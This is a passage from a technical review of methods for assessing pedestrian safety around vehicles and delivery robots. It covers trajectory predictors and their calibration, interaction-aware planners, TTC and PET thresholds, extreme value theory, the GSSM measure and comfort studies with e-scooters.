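Distance errors also don't show whether a forecast is physically plausible. *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux, 2023) compared constant velocity, social forces, the geometric collision-avoidance model ORCA, a plain recurrent network and Social-LSTM. It used the five outdoor scenes and laboratory corridor experiments with average densities of up to three people per square metre.

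The networks generally had the lowest ADE. Over 4.8 s in the outdoor scenes, the constant-velocity model's error was nearly twice that of the other models, whereas Schöller and colleagues found the opposite on the same scenes. Such rankings evidently depend a lot on how each team trains its networks and splits the data.

But many of the networks' predicted paths ran through each other, especially in dense crowds. The social force model's share of collisions was closest to that in the real dense-crowd tracks. ORCA predicted no collisions, but its long-range errors were very large above two people per square metre.

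Korbmacher and colleagues counted a collision whenever two people, drawn as circles, overlapped. With a radius of 0.1 m, the real dense-crowd tracks contained almost no collisions, and with 0.2 m they contained many, because people in dense crowds do touch. They therefore proposed a measure based on TTC, which changed much less with the radius. At each moment, they took each person's lowest TTC with any neighbour, capped at 12 s, then averaged these values and inverted the result.

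They also added TTC to the training of Social-LSTM, so that the software minimised

$$L = \sum_{t}\|\hat{\mathbf p}_t - \mathbf p_t\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{t} \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s(\text{TTC}_t - \delta)}}$$

The second term is a penalty that rises towards one as the lowest TTC falls below $\delta$. The constant $s$ sets how sharply it rises, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty halved the predicted collisions in the outdoor scenes without increasing ADE, and cut them by 20% in the dense corridors.

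Penalizing predicted collisions during training improves crowd forecasts, but an assessor should be careful with models trained this way. Pedestrians rarely walk into each other, so a predicted collision between two of them is nearly always an error. A predicted collision between a pedestrian and a car, however, may be what the assessor is looking for. If the penalty also covers cars, the network learns to predict that people will get out of a car's way.

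In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) instead give the network TTC as an input. They used drone recordings of one junction without signals in Aachen, with 2,099 pedestrians and 2,436 motor vehicles. Each network predicted 2.4 s of movement from the preceding 1.6 s. The extra inputs were the constant-velocity TTC to up to nine vehicles, and whether the pedestrian was on the zebra crossing or in one of three places where people cross informally. In training, they also gave 20% more weight to errors above 1 m along either axis.

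| Network | ADE | FDE | Final error above 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only, ordinary training | 0.210 m | 0.550 m | 12.7% |
| Positions only, large errors weighted | 0.190 m | 0.503 m | 10.2% |
| TTC and crossing zones added, large errors weighted | 0.184 m | 0.491 m | 9.6% |

About four fifths of the reduction in large final errors came from the change in training, and the rest from the network with TTC and crossing zones. Avineri and colleagues did not test those two inputs separately. Appending both to the positions raised ADE to 1.56 m, and they helped only after a separate part of the network had compressed them. The coding of TTC may partly explain this, because the slots for absent vehicles were filled with zeros, and a TTC of zero normally means contact.

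They also left out a constant-velocity baseline. Goldhammer and colleagues' constant-velocity error of 27.6 cm per second, from another German junction, would give a final error of about 0.66 m after 2.4 s, so the gain over constant velocity may be around a quarter. This gain is unlikely to come from people who are about to step off the kerb. While they stand there, their constant-velocity TTC is undefined, and the new input adds little in the case where prediction most needs improving.

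### Checking the probabilities

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about 10% of the paths given a probability of 10% should occur. Nobody follows a predicted path exactly, so the tester has to define an event to check, such as the pedestrian entering the car's path before the car has passed.

*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) evaluates predictors that output a two-dimensional normal distribution by comparing true positions with the distribution's contours. If the distribution is right, 39% of true positions fall within one standard deviation, 86% within two and 99% within three. Lower shares mean the predictor is overconfident.

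*Reliable Probabilistic Human Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Applications* (2024) recommends plotting observed frequency against stated confidence. On its reliability scale, 100% is perfect agreement, and a reliable predictor averages at least 95% with a minimum of at least 90%. The accuracy-focused networks that Hetzel and colleagues tested averaged 83% to 89% and tended to be overconfident. Their own network averaged 98.3% on drone recordings of German junctions, with a minimum of 94.8%. On another drone dataset, it averaged 94.3% with a minimum of 84.6%, below both thresholds.

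These scores apply to the pedestrian's position at each separate time step. The network also assigns a confidence to each of its 20 final paths. These confidences come from rankings and need not add up to one, so an assessor can't use them as the weights in a collision probability.

Calibration gets worse in new places. One network that Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested had an average calibration error of 0.109 when its training data came from the same scenes as the test, and 0.196 when it didn't. They also connected predictors to a simulated robot among recorded pedestrians. In one scene, the robot collided in 20% of runs with a version of that network that had an ADE of 1.14 m, and in 9% with a better calibrated version that had an ADE of 3.25 m, but there were only 44 runs of each. With a different network in the same scene, collisions rose from 9% to 16% after retraining that hardly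 changed its calibration. The evidence that calibration prevents collisions is therefore suggestive at best.

Calibration isn't enough. A predictor that gives everyone at the kerb the average chance of stepping out is perfectly calibrated but can't tell who will do it. A calibrated predictor can also be badly wrong in the dangerous cases. Suppose it forecasts a 10% chance of stepping out for each of 1,000 pedestrians, and 100 of them step out. For 50 of the 1,000, a parked van hides the approaching car, and 15 of those 50 step out. The predictor is calibrated overall, but it forecasts 10% for pedestrians who can't see the car when their actual rate is 30%.

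To find such errors, an assessor can test the dangerous cases separately:

1. Define them using only what was known when the predictor made its forecast, for example a pedestrian within 3 m of the car's path and a car 1 to 3 s away. Picking cases by outcome, such as everyone who stepped out, would make even a perfect predictor look too low.
2. For each case, add up the weights of the predicted paths that enter the car's path before it has passed.
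3. Group the cases by this probability and count how often the event happened in each group.
4. Put a 95% confidence interval around each observed share and see whether it contains the average prediction.

For the 15 people out of 50, the interval runs from 19% to 44%, well above the stated 10%. *EGT* (2026) includes a similar test of predictions about whether a simulated robot manages to follow a path. In the group with the lowest predictions, the average prediction was 6.6%, but the robot succeeded 21.3% of the time, with an interval from 12.9% to 33.1%. Those predictions erred on the cautious side because they underestimated success, but a forecast that underestimated how often people step out would understate the danger.

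Checking low-probability forecasts takes a lot of data. About 225 independent cases are enough to check a 10% forecast to within two percentage points (one standard error), but checking a 1% forecast to within a tenth of its value, or 0.1 percentage points, takes about 10,000. Overlapping samples from the same person aren't independent, and the 59,095 test samples in Avineri and colleagues' study came from at most about 420 pedestrians.

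Correcting the probabilities afterwards only partly solves the problem. *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021) reports that temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a network's probabilities with one number, reduced the average calibration error from 8.6% to 6.4%. But common cases largely determine that number, so it may not correct the probabilities for rare ones. If an assessor can't collect enough dangerous cases, it is better to show results for a range of assumed probabilities, as with the share of pedestrians who stop.

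### When the forecast depends on the plan

So far the predictor has treated pedestrians as if the machine had no effect on them. In a crowd, this can make a robot stop. Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot 0.6 m wide, with a gap of 0.4 m between them. Even a perfect forecast of where they would walk without the robot leaves it no way through, so it stops, although real pedestrians would move apart a little.

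Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the freezing robot problem. They argue that people get through crowds by making room for each other, and that a robot that ignores this cooperation will find every path blocked. Earlier researchers had blamed uncertain forecasts and tried to make them more precise, but Trautman and Krause argue that greater precision does little to solve the problem.

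Their remedy is to predict the movements of the people and the robot jointly. They multiply the separate forecasts by a factor that makes any combination of paths unlikely if two of them come too close. The robot then follows its own path from the most probable combination. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a version of this method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, completing 488 runs with several planners. A noncooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this cooperative one. At about one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control. A member of the team stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved.

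An assessor shouldn't use such a joint model to estimate collision probability. It makes close passes improbable by assumption, and Trautman and colleagues concede that its description of people is presumably not correct.

Another approach is to make a separate forecast for each plan. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) frames the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The planner needs the forecast to choose X, but the forecast depends on X, so the planner usually forecasts the response to each of many candidate plans. *Off The Beaten Sidewalk* (2020) uses a simpler version that treats the vehicle's path as fixed and predicts how pedestrians will respond, for example by yielding.

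A planner whose forecasts depend on its own plans can come to expect everyone to give way. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) simulated a car joining a road from a ramp, with other drivers who varied in how cooperative they were. Three planners of this kind collided in 15% to 25% of runs because they overestimated how readily others would yield, while a planner with fixed forecasts collided in 10%. Their proposed method considers several possible responses and updates the probability of each along every candidate plan. It had no collisions in 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The other planners also had 20 runs each, so the gap between 10% and 25% is only three collisions.

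Their car also tests whether others will yield by moving forward assertively and watching the response. This is normal driving between two cars merging slowly, but doing it to a pedestrian means using the threat of being hit to find out whether they will stop. The simulations included no pedestrians.

A network trained on recordings can also overestimate how often people yield. Suppose the recordings contain 100 drivers who kept their speed, and the pedestrian waited in 95 of those cases. In 60 of the 100, the pedestrian had waved the driver on, which the tracks don't show. All five people who walked out were among the other 40. The network would learn that 5% of people walk out in front of a car that keeps its speed. But if a machine can't recognise a wave and keeps its speed regardless, 12.5% of the people who haven't waved (5 of the 40) would walk out in front of it.

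Pedestrians may also become less likely to wait for a particular machine over time if they learn that it always stops. Prédhumeau and colleagues cite three experiments in which people treated an apparently driverless vehicle like an ordinary one, but such studies cover first encounters.

An assessor can deal with this by calculating the risk of a plan twice, once with the predicted responses and once assuming that nobody gives way. If the first result is 2% and the second is 40%, the plan relies heavily on people getting out of the way. The first result alone would give a good score to a machine that forces pedestrians to yield.

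### Whether to use one, and whose

Most of the work in using a learned model is recording enough local encounters to train it and check its probabilities. The assessor has to repeat at least the check when the site or the machine changes. Running the model takes little computation. The parameters of Hetzel and colleagues' network take up 4.5 MB, and it processes a batch of 64 inputs in 15.5 ms on a desktop graphics card.

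A learned predictor is hard to justify for a before-and-after study, or for forecasts of about a second, where assuming constant velocity usually works well enough. It is most useful for forecasts beyond two seconds, at places where people choose between a few distinct actions and the assessor has recordings of them doing so near vehicles. With few recordings, a social force model with explicit decisions is probably the better choice, because an assessor can see and dispute its assumptions.

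If the machine already has a learned predictor, reusing it to assess the machine's plans might save work, but it would undermine the assessment. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes experiments that altered the forecasts inside driving networks. When the experimenters moved other vehicles' predicted positions onto the car's planned path, the networks typically slowed the car or steered it around them. So if a predictor underestimates the chance that someone will step out from behind a van, the planner will tend to choose a plan that doesn't allow enough for it. An assessor using the same predictor will make the same mistake and approve the plan.

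Choosing the path with the lowest estimated risk makes this worse. A planner that compares 400 candidate paths this way will tend to pick one whose risk its predictor has underestimated, even if the predictor's estimates are right on average.

A second network from a different supplier is only partly independent, since two networks trained on the same public recordings will have the same gaps in their training data, such as small children or people in wheelchairs. The assessor should use different recordings and, if possible, a different sensor and type of model. An easy addition is the constant-velocity calculation, with a second case in which anyone standing near the vehicle's path starts moving at walking pace. It will give more false alarms than a good network, but it needs no training data, so gaps in the planner's recordings can't affect it.

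## Setting thresholds and checking a measure against crashes

An indicator turns an encounter into a number, but the assessor still has to decide which numbers count as dangerous. Most studies borrow a threshold from earlier ones, which is convenient but often wrong. Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't show that the encounters beyond it are related to crashes.

### Where 1.5 seconds comes from

The most common threshold for TTC is 1.5 s. It dates from the early 1980s, and some later studies arrived at higher values. Researchers usually justify it by reaction time. Jiao and colleagues cite findings that drivers need 1 to 1.3 s to respond to an obstacle, so a driver who notices a pedestrian at a TTC of 1.5 s has very little time left to brake.

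The same reasoning shows why the number doesn't transfer. For someone standing in the road, the smallest TTC at which the machine or driver can still stop is

$$T_{\min} = t_r + \frac{v}{2a}$$

where $t_r$ is the reaction time, $v$ the speed and $a$ the braking deceleration. The reaction times and decelerations in the table are assumptions, chosen to be plausible.

| Who is approaching | Speed | Reaction time | Braking | Smallest TTC that allows a stop |
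|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | 1.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 2 m/s² | 0.6 s |
| Automated car | 8 m/s | 0.3 s | 6 m/s² | 1.0 s |
| Human driver | 4 m/s | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 1.3 s |
| Human driver | 8 m/s | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 1.7 s |
| Human driver | 16 m/s | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 2.3 s |

A threshold of 1.5 s misses encounters in which a driver at 16 m/s could no longer stop in time, and it flags a delivery robot that has more than twice the time it needs to stop.

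The gaps that pedestrians normally accept also differ between places. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (Anowar, Haque and colleagues, 2025) uses video from nine intersections in Dhaka, where pedestrians routinely accept gaps of two seconds or less. It defines a conflict as any encounter with a PET below 5 s, a limit between the 4 s and 6 s used in the studies it cites. At one intersection this gave 29,744 conflicts in two hours, or about four every second. A threshold that includes so many encounters no longer picks out unusual ones. Other pedestrian studies have used PET limits of 3 s and 1.5 s, so "conflict" can mean very different things in two papers that use the same indicator.

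Thresholds also vary with the purpose. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) takes three TTC limits for car-following from the literature: 1.25 s for weaving sections, 1.5 s for real-time prediction and 4 s for a measure that adds up severity over time. The choice of limit made little difference to what TTC missed. If the car in front had suddenly braked at 6 m/s², Laughter calculated that 14.4% of the moments TTC classed as safe would have ended in a collision with the 1.25 s limit, and 13.6% with the 4 s limit. In 51% of the moments, TTC had no value because the car behind wasn't yet the faster one, so no threshold could flag them.

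### Setting a threshold from local data

The simplest remedy is to take the threshold from recordings of the site. *Pedestrian safety evaluation of signalized intersections using surrogate safety measures* derives the limits between severity levels for crossings in Mumbai from the cumulative distribution of PET there.

Suppose an assessor records the lowest time-to-collision (TTC) in each of 2,000 encounters at a crossing and wants to flag the most extreme 1%. The threshold is then the 20th lowest value. The true 1% point could plausibly lie anywhere between about the 11th and the 29th lowest values, so the assessor should report that range. If half of the encounters have no TTC, the assessor also has to say whether the 1% refers to all encounters or only to those with a TTC.

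If an assessor calculates a percentile threshold separately for each site, the same share of encounters, such as 1%, will count as conflicts at every site, so the conflict rates can't be used to compare them. To compare two sites, machines or software versions, the assessor should set the threshold on a baseline and apply it unchanged to the others.

For a measure that triggers an action, it makes more sense to start from the false alarms the operator will accept. Suppose a delivery robot has 500 harmless encounters a day and the operator tolerates one needless emergency stop a week. The threshold should then be one that only one in 3,500 harmless encounters crosses. In a recording of 35,000 harmless encounters, or 70 days of driving, about ten would cross it, which is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within about a third. In a recording of 3,500, only about one would, which is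 too few to set the threshold. The assessor then applies the threshold to dangerous encounters and counts how many it catches in time. If it catches too few, the operator has to accept more false alarms or find a better indicator.

Some researchers instead choose the threshold that best reproduces an existing count. *Determination If Vissim And Ssam Could Estimate Pedestrian-Vehicle Conflicts At Signalized Intersections* describes a search for the TTC and PET limits at which the number of simulated conflicts came closest to the number observed in 42 hours of video from seven intersections. Because the video counts are also counts of conflicts, matching them doesn't test whether the thresholds predict crashes.

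### Three meanings of "valid"

When researchers call a surrogate measure valid, they may be making any of three claims:

- *Separation*: the measure gives crashes, or the moments before them, more dangerous values than ordinary encounters.
- *Ranking*: places or systems with worse values have more crashes.
- *Prediction*: the measure gives the right number of crashes per year.

A measure can do well on one check against crashes and badly on another. One that predicts ten times the actual number of crashes at every junction still ranks the junctions perfectly. A measure can also separate crashes from harmless encounters very well in a test with equal numbers of both, yet rank junctions badly because the number of encounters it flags mostly reflects how busy each junction is.

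The kind of validity a measure needs depends on its use. Triggering an emergency brake requires separation, comparing two machines requires ranking, and stating a crash rate requires prediction, which is the hardest to establish. The test of evasive acceleration on 658 crashes assessed only separation.

### Conflict counts beside crash records

Anowar and colleagues' data allow a direct check of whether pedestrian conflicts rank intersections in the same order as pedestrian crashes do. The table lists the conflicts from two peak hours of video beside the daytime pedestrian crashes that police recorded at the same intersections from 2016 to 2020.

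| Intersection | Conflicts (PET below 5 s) | Pedestrian crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Abul Hotel | 29,744 | 4 |
| Mirpur 1 | 27,568 | 4 |
| Bangla Motor | 25,223 | 4 |
| Paltan | 16,229 | 4 |
| Shahbagh | 11,342 | 3 |
| Bonolota Market | 8,750 | 3 |
| Motsho Bhaban | 8,662 | 8 |
| Shishu Mela | 7,599 | 2 |
| Bijoy Sarani | 5,865 | 4 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.01. The intersection with the most crashes has fewer than a third as many conflicts as the one at the top of the table.

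The crash counts are too small to show that the measure failed. If all nine intersections were equally dangerous, with four crashes each on average, chance would give the counts a variance of about 4. Their actual variance is 2.75. The crash records therefore contain no sign that the intersections differ, and even a perfect measure could not have matched them. Showing that one site is twice as dangerous as another takes roughly 15 crashes at the safer site and 30 at the other. At four crashes in five years, the safer site would need almost 19 years to reach 15. Checking whether a measure ranks sites correctly therefore requires either many sites or very dangerous ones.

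A more encouraging result comes from rear-end conflicts between vehicles. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold approach*, used video from three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia. Their figures work out at 248, 150 and 109 conflicts an hour, and the same approaches had averages of 4.7, 3.3 and 0.3 rear-end crashes a year. The order is the same, although three sites fall into the right order by luck one time in six. The ratio isn't constant, however. The worst site had 2.3 times as many conflicts as the best but 14 times as many crashes, so anyone who scaled up from the best site would have badly underestimated the worst. (The best site had just one crash in three years, so the 14 is itself very uncertain.)

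*Smart intersections using video analytics to identify crash patterns before they happen*, the transport consultancy Kittelson's account of its own work, reports a strong correlation between conflicts and crashes for pedestrians. About 75% of the intersections with a confirmed vehicle-pedestrian conflict during one week of video had a vehicle-pedestrian crash within a five-year period. For cyclists, the figure was about 60%. Where a confirmed conflict occurred in one zone of an intersection, there was about a 60% chance of a crash in the same zone.

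The 75% means little without the corresponding figure for intersections that had no confirmed conflict. If 75% of those also had a crash, confirmed conflicts would not help identify the intersections with crashes. The result for zones is more interesting because it's harder to explain by some intersections being busier, but it needs the same comparison. Kittelson also found that human reviewers confirmed 5% of the events flagged by the software, and concluded that analysts could skip the review and use the flagged events directly. That works only if the percentage is about the same everywhere. If it were 2% at one intersection and 10% at another, the same number of flagged events would mean five times as many conflicts at the second.

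Choosing sites for their crash records can also bias the comparison. Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDOT, measured PET between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists at 15 intersections, six of which it had selected using crash data. Sites with bad records have usually been unlucky as well as dangerous, so their crashes tend to fall afterwards regardless of the conflicts measured there. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing sites without looking at their crash records, or by comparing the conflicts with crashes from later years.

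None of these comparisons involves automated machines, so even a firm result for human drivers would have to be established again for a robot.

### Extrapolating from close encounters to crashes

With extreme value theory, researchers can estimate crash numbers without assuming a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate floods higher than any on record.

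1. Divide the recording into equal periods, such as hours or signal cycles, and take the lowest TTC in each.
2. Reverse the sign, so that a TTC of 2.0 s becomes −2.0 s. The most dangerous values are now the largest, and a crash is a value of zero or more.
3. Fit a generalised extreme value distribution to these values. It has a location $\mu$, which says where the values lie, a scale $\sigma$, which says how spread out they are, and a shape $\xi$, which says how quickly the tail thins out.
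4. Calculate how much of the fitted distribution lies above zero:

$$P(\text{crash in a period}) = 1 - \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{0-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

When the shape parameter $\xi$ is zero, the bracket and its exponent become $e^{\mu/\sigma}$. When $\xi$ is negative, the distribution has an upper end point, and the crash probability is zero if this end point is below zero.

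Suppose the fit for a crossing, using one-hour periods, gives a location of −2.0 s and a scale of 0.4 s. Zero is then five scale units above the location. With a shape of −0.1, the bracket is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and raising it to the power of 10 gives 0.00098. The last column is calculated for 12 hours of traffic a day.

| Shape | Crash probability per hour | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 75 |
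| 0 | 0.0067 | 29 |
| −0.1 | 0.00098 | 4.3 |
| −0.15 | 0.0001 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the shape parameter from 0 to −0.15 lowers the estimated crash rate by a factor of about 70, but the data can barely distinguish the two values. One hour in ten has a TTC below 1.10 s with a shape of 0, and below 1.24 s with a shape of −0.15. By the standard large-sample formula, the standard error of the shape is about 0.07 with 100 hours of recording and about 0.02 with around 1,000 hours. If the best estimate from 100 hours is −0.1, the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.04, which corresponds to anywhere from no crashes to about 46 a year.

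Small measurement biases also affect the estimated crash rate. With a shape parameter of −0.1, tracking software that underestimates every TTC by 0.2 s would raise the estimate by a factor of 2.6.

Another method, peaks over threshold, uses every value beyond a high threshold instead of one per period. It fits a related distribution with the same kind of shape parameter. Yue and colleagues prefer it because it discards less data, but analysts must again make a choice, this time of the threshold. One that is too lax lets ordinary encounters distort the fit, while one that is too strict leaves too few values for a stable estimate. Analysts have used the most extreme 5%, 10% or 12% of values. Yue and colleagues instead estimate the threshold together with the rest of the model, by fitting one distribution to ordinary conflicts and another to extreme ones, and they report better crash estimates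 than with the older methods. Anis and colleagues prefer one value per period because successive values from the same encounter aren't independent, and peaks over threshold needs an extra step to deal with that.

Yue and colleagues estimate yearly crashes by scaling the total risk in a recording up to a full year. Their longest recordings lasted four hours. With 12 hours of traffic a day, the scaling factor is about 1,100, and the estimate assumes that those four hours were typical of the year.

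The method also assumes that a crash is a conflict that went slightly further. This is plausible when two alert people misjudge a gap, but much less so when a driver is looking at a phone or a robot's camera fails to detect a child. The worst encounter in an ordinary hour probably involves people who saw each other and left too little room. If most crashes happen because someone saw nothing, they come from a different population, and we can't learn about them by fitting the tail of the observed conflicts. This is the main objection to using the method on a learned planner, because the planner's most serious failures may occur without any slightly less serious ones to observe.

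Anowar and colleagues found that the standard extrapolation formula predicted far too many crashes, which they attribute to the habitual risk-taking of pedestrians in Dhaka. They therefore subtract the average risk across signal cycles, plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and count only what remains. But this treats the usual level of risk as harmless, so an intersection where every cycle is equally dangerous would be rated perfectly safe.

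There may be a simpler explanation, because the analysis seems to have left out the change of sign in step 2. That omission would produce enormous overestimates by itself. The fitted location in the most basic model is +2.3 s, close to the average PET at these intersections. Under the formula above, any location greater than zero implies a crash in more than 63% of periods, whatever the shape. If the sign change was left out, the correction for local habits is compensating for a calculation error.

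Some uses don't require extrapolating to zero. Anis and colleagues define risk as the probability that two-dimensional TTC falls below a critical value above zero. Their areas under the ROC curve of 0.75 to 0.89 therefore measure how well they predict very close encounters, and are weak evidence about crashes. *Using Extreme Value Theory to Evaluate the Leading Pedestrian Interval Road Safety Intervention* (Hewett, Fawcett and colleagues, 2023) models extreme PET values before and after a change that gives pedestrians a head start at traffic lights, with untreated sites for comparison. Much of the error in the shape should cancel out in such comparisons, so an assessor should trust extreme value theory more for them than for estimating an absolute number of crashes.

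### The Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure

Jiao and colleagues apply extreme value theory differently. Their Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM), published in its final form in 2026, uses a neural network to learn what spacing is normal in each situation and scores how extreme the current spacing is. Training requires no crash data or danger labels.

The calculation starts from the chance that a randomly chosen encounter in the same context $X$ has a spacing $S$ greater than the present one, $s$. In $n$ such encounters, the chance that all of them have more space is $\Pr(S > s \mid X)^n$. GSSM finds the $n$ at which this chance is one half, and takes its logarithm:

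$$\text{GSSM}(s, X) = \log_{10}\left[\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \Pr(S > s \mid X)}\right]$$

If the current spacing is the median for its context, $n$ is 1 and the score is 0. If only 1% of encounters are closer, $n$ is 69 and the score is 1.84. If 0.1% are closer, the score is 2.84.

The network models spacing as a log-normal distribution and estimates its two parameters from the context. In the basic version, the context is sizes, speeds, headings and the direction of the other road user. Fuller versions add weather, lighting, road surface and the previous 2.5 s of movement, and these additions generally improved the results.

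For one of these fuller versions, Jiao and colleagues set the danger threshold at 2.52, which gave the highest precision among thresholds that caught at least 85% of dangerous events. Only about one normal encounter in 480 has a spacing smaller than this threshold allows. If the median spacing is 20 m and the logarithm of spacing has a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is equivalent to 4.8 m. With a median of 10 m and the same standard deviation, it is equivalent to 2.4 m. GSSM therefore sets a local percentile for every context automatically.

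GSSM assumes that dangerous encounters develop out of normal ones and that, in a given context, less space always means more risk. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* that rarity is not the same as danger. For example, it is rare but harmless for a robot to pass unusually close to a wall-mounted bench at walking pace. If everybody tailgates, GSSM will give tailgating a low score even though it is dangerous. Treating Dhaka's usual level of risk as harmless raises the same problem.

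### What the 2,591 events show

The main results come from a version of the model trained only on drone recordings of lane changes on German motorways. Jiao and colleagues drew about 522,000 samples from those recordings and trained it on 80% of them. They then tested it on American crashes and near-crashes without retraining it.

The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous events that receive an alert. The curve plots one against the other for every threshold. GSSM scored 0.900, the best of four simpler indicators scored 0.842, and two-dimensional TTC scored 0.818. GSSM's advantage was in accuracy, as its median warning of 2.60 s was slightly shorter than two-dimensional TTC's 2.83 s.

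It is impressive that a model trained on German motorways works at all on American crashes. But the 2,591 events include 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes, so the result is mostly about near-crashes. The recordings also don't identify which road user the car hit or nearly hit. Jiao and colleagues inferred this from agreement among the measures under test, and dropped events without enough agreement. This removed 172 of the 282 available crashes. In the remaining crashes, several measures had already detected a rising risk, which probably makes all the measures look better than they are.

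The test set contained 3,777 safe periods, so about 41% of the cases were dangerous. Precision depends heavily on that share. At 90% recall, GSSM's precision was 81%, which means false alarms in 14% of safe periods. If only one encounter in 1,000 were dangerous, the same threshold would give about 160 false alarms for every correct one.

Only 31 events involved pedestrians, cyclists or animals. For these, Jiao and colleagues report a score that considers only thresholds catching at least 80% of dangerous events, where 1 means no false alarms. A fuller version of GSSM scored 0.379, compared with 0.926 for rear-end events. The simpler indicators scored 0.090 or below, so GSSM may still be the best choice near people, though it isn't yet a good one.

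Li and colleagues tested GSSM independently, using a similar score that covers thresholds catching at least 90% of dangerous events. On one set of American recordings, GSSM scored 82.8%, slightly below the time advantage measure at 84.0%. On crashes from the same programme that Jiao and colleagues used, GSSM scored 76.5%, while the simpler indicators scored between 44% and 52%. GSSM's advantage seems real, but it varies with the data.

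### The same model on simulated crashes

In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the released GSSM model unchanged to DeepAccident, a collection of simulated crashes and other drives. The model's AUROC was 0.567, little better than guessing. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.226, compared with about 0.20 for guessing, since about a fifth of the drives end in a collision. TTC and PET, calculated in various ways, had AUROCs between 0.646 and 0.685. Luo and colleagues' own score, FutureRisk, reached 0.793, but they had trained it on other drives from the same collection.

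The simulation may be part of the explanation, because simulated drivers needn't keep the same distances as real ones, and GSSM uses real drivers' behavior as its baseline. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in the other direction, when a risk score trained only on simulated driving hardly worked on real recordings. But simulation can't be the whole explanation, because the same GSSM model had an AUROC of 0.817 on Bench2Drive, which is also simulated.

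The labels probably matter more. Jiao and colleagues tested whether GSSM could tell dangerous encounters from safe ones, and 96% of the dangerous ones were near-crashes. In DeepAccident, only collisions count as positive, so a drive in which two cars miss each other by centimetres is labelled negative. GSSM correctly gives such a drive a high score, which lowers its AUROC. Jiao and colleagues also excluded hard braking from their safe periods, which made those periods easier to recognise. These differences would also explain part of TTC's poor result. Bench2Drive has no collision labels, so Luo and colleagues labelled a drive as a collision if the outlines of two road users overlapped, which may suit a measure based on spacing.

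The type of encounter could also contribute. In Jiao and colleagues' own tests, GSSM's score was 0.926 for rear-end events, 0.599 for crossing and turning vehicles, and 0.379 for pedestrians, cyclists and animals. A collection with many junction crashes would therefore be hard for GSSM even if the traffic were real.

Removing the near misses from DeepAccident and recalculating the AUROC would be a fairly easy test of the explanation based on labels. If the AUROC rises well above 0.567, the model still detects danger in simulated traffic but can't predict which dangerous encounters will end in contact. If it doesn't, the normal spacing the model learned has failed to transfer. Until this is tested, an assessor who wants to use GSSM at a new site should first record ordinary encounters there and check that about one in 480 exceeds the threshold of 2.52. If one in 20 does, the spacing the model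 learned as normal doesn't fit the site, and its scores there can't be compared with the published ones.

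## Assessing robots that move among pedestrians

A delivery robot on a pavement is slower and lighter than a car, but it works much closer to people. Pavements have no lanes, and passing within a metre of someone is normal. A bump at walking pace may do no harm, but a robot can make people uneasy without touching them. An assessor therefore has to measure comfort as well as the risk of injury, and can't simply reuse thresholds from road traffic.

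### Why road thresholds flag ordinary passing

Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s past a lamp post 0.8 m to one side of their path. PTTC, the distance divided by the speed of approach, falls to 2 × 0.8/1.4 = 1.14 s before it rises again. This is below the usual road threshold of 1.5 s, so walking past the post would count as a conflict. If a robot comes the other way at 1.0 m/s and passes at the same distance, the minimum PTTC is 0.67 s.

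A TTC threshold of 1.5 s also flags too much, because a delivery robot can still stop when TTC is less than half that.

A lower threshold would flag fewer of these encounters, but choosing one requires evidence about which passes people mind.

### Discomfort around e-scooters

The best evidence so far comes from e-scooters. Jafari and Liu (2024), in *Pedestrians' safety using projected time-to-collision to electric scooters*, had ten students ride and walk in a 3 m wide lane marked out in a hallway. The e-scooter met an oncoming pedestrian in 100 trials and overtook one in another 100, at no more than 5 m/s. After each trial, the pedestrian rated their discomfort from 0 (comfortable) to 6 (collision).

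The median minimum PTTC was 0.52 s when the two met head-on and 1.24 s when the scooter overtook, with a lateral gap of about 1.3 m in both cases. A 1.5 s threshold would therefore flag the typical pass of either kind, yet the average discomfort rating was about 1.5, between "slightly uncomfortable" and "uncomfortable".

For head-on passes, discomfort $D$ depended strongly on the minimum PTTC:

$$D = 33.9\,e^{-6.5\,\text{PTTC}}$$

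This curve gives 2.5 at 0.4 s, 0.4 at 0.7 s and almost 0 at 1.5 s. Its R² was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the scooter rode through groups of five pedestrians, the curve's R² was 0.65 for those facing the scooter.

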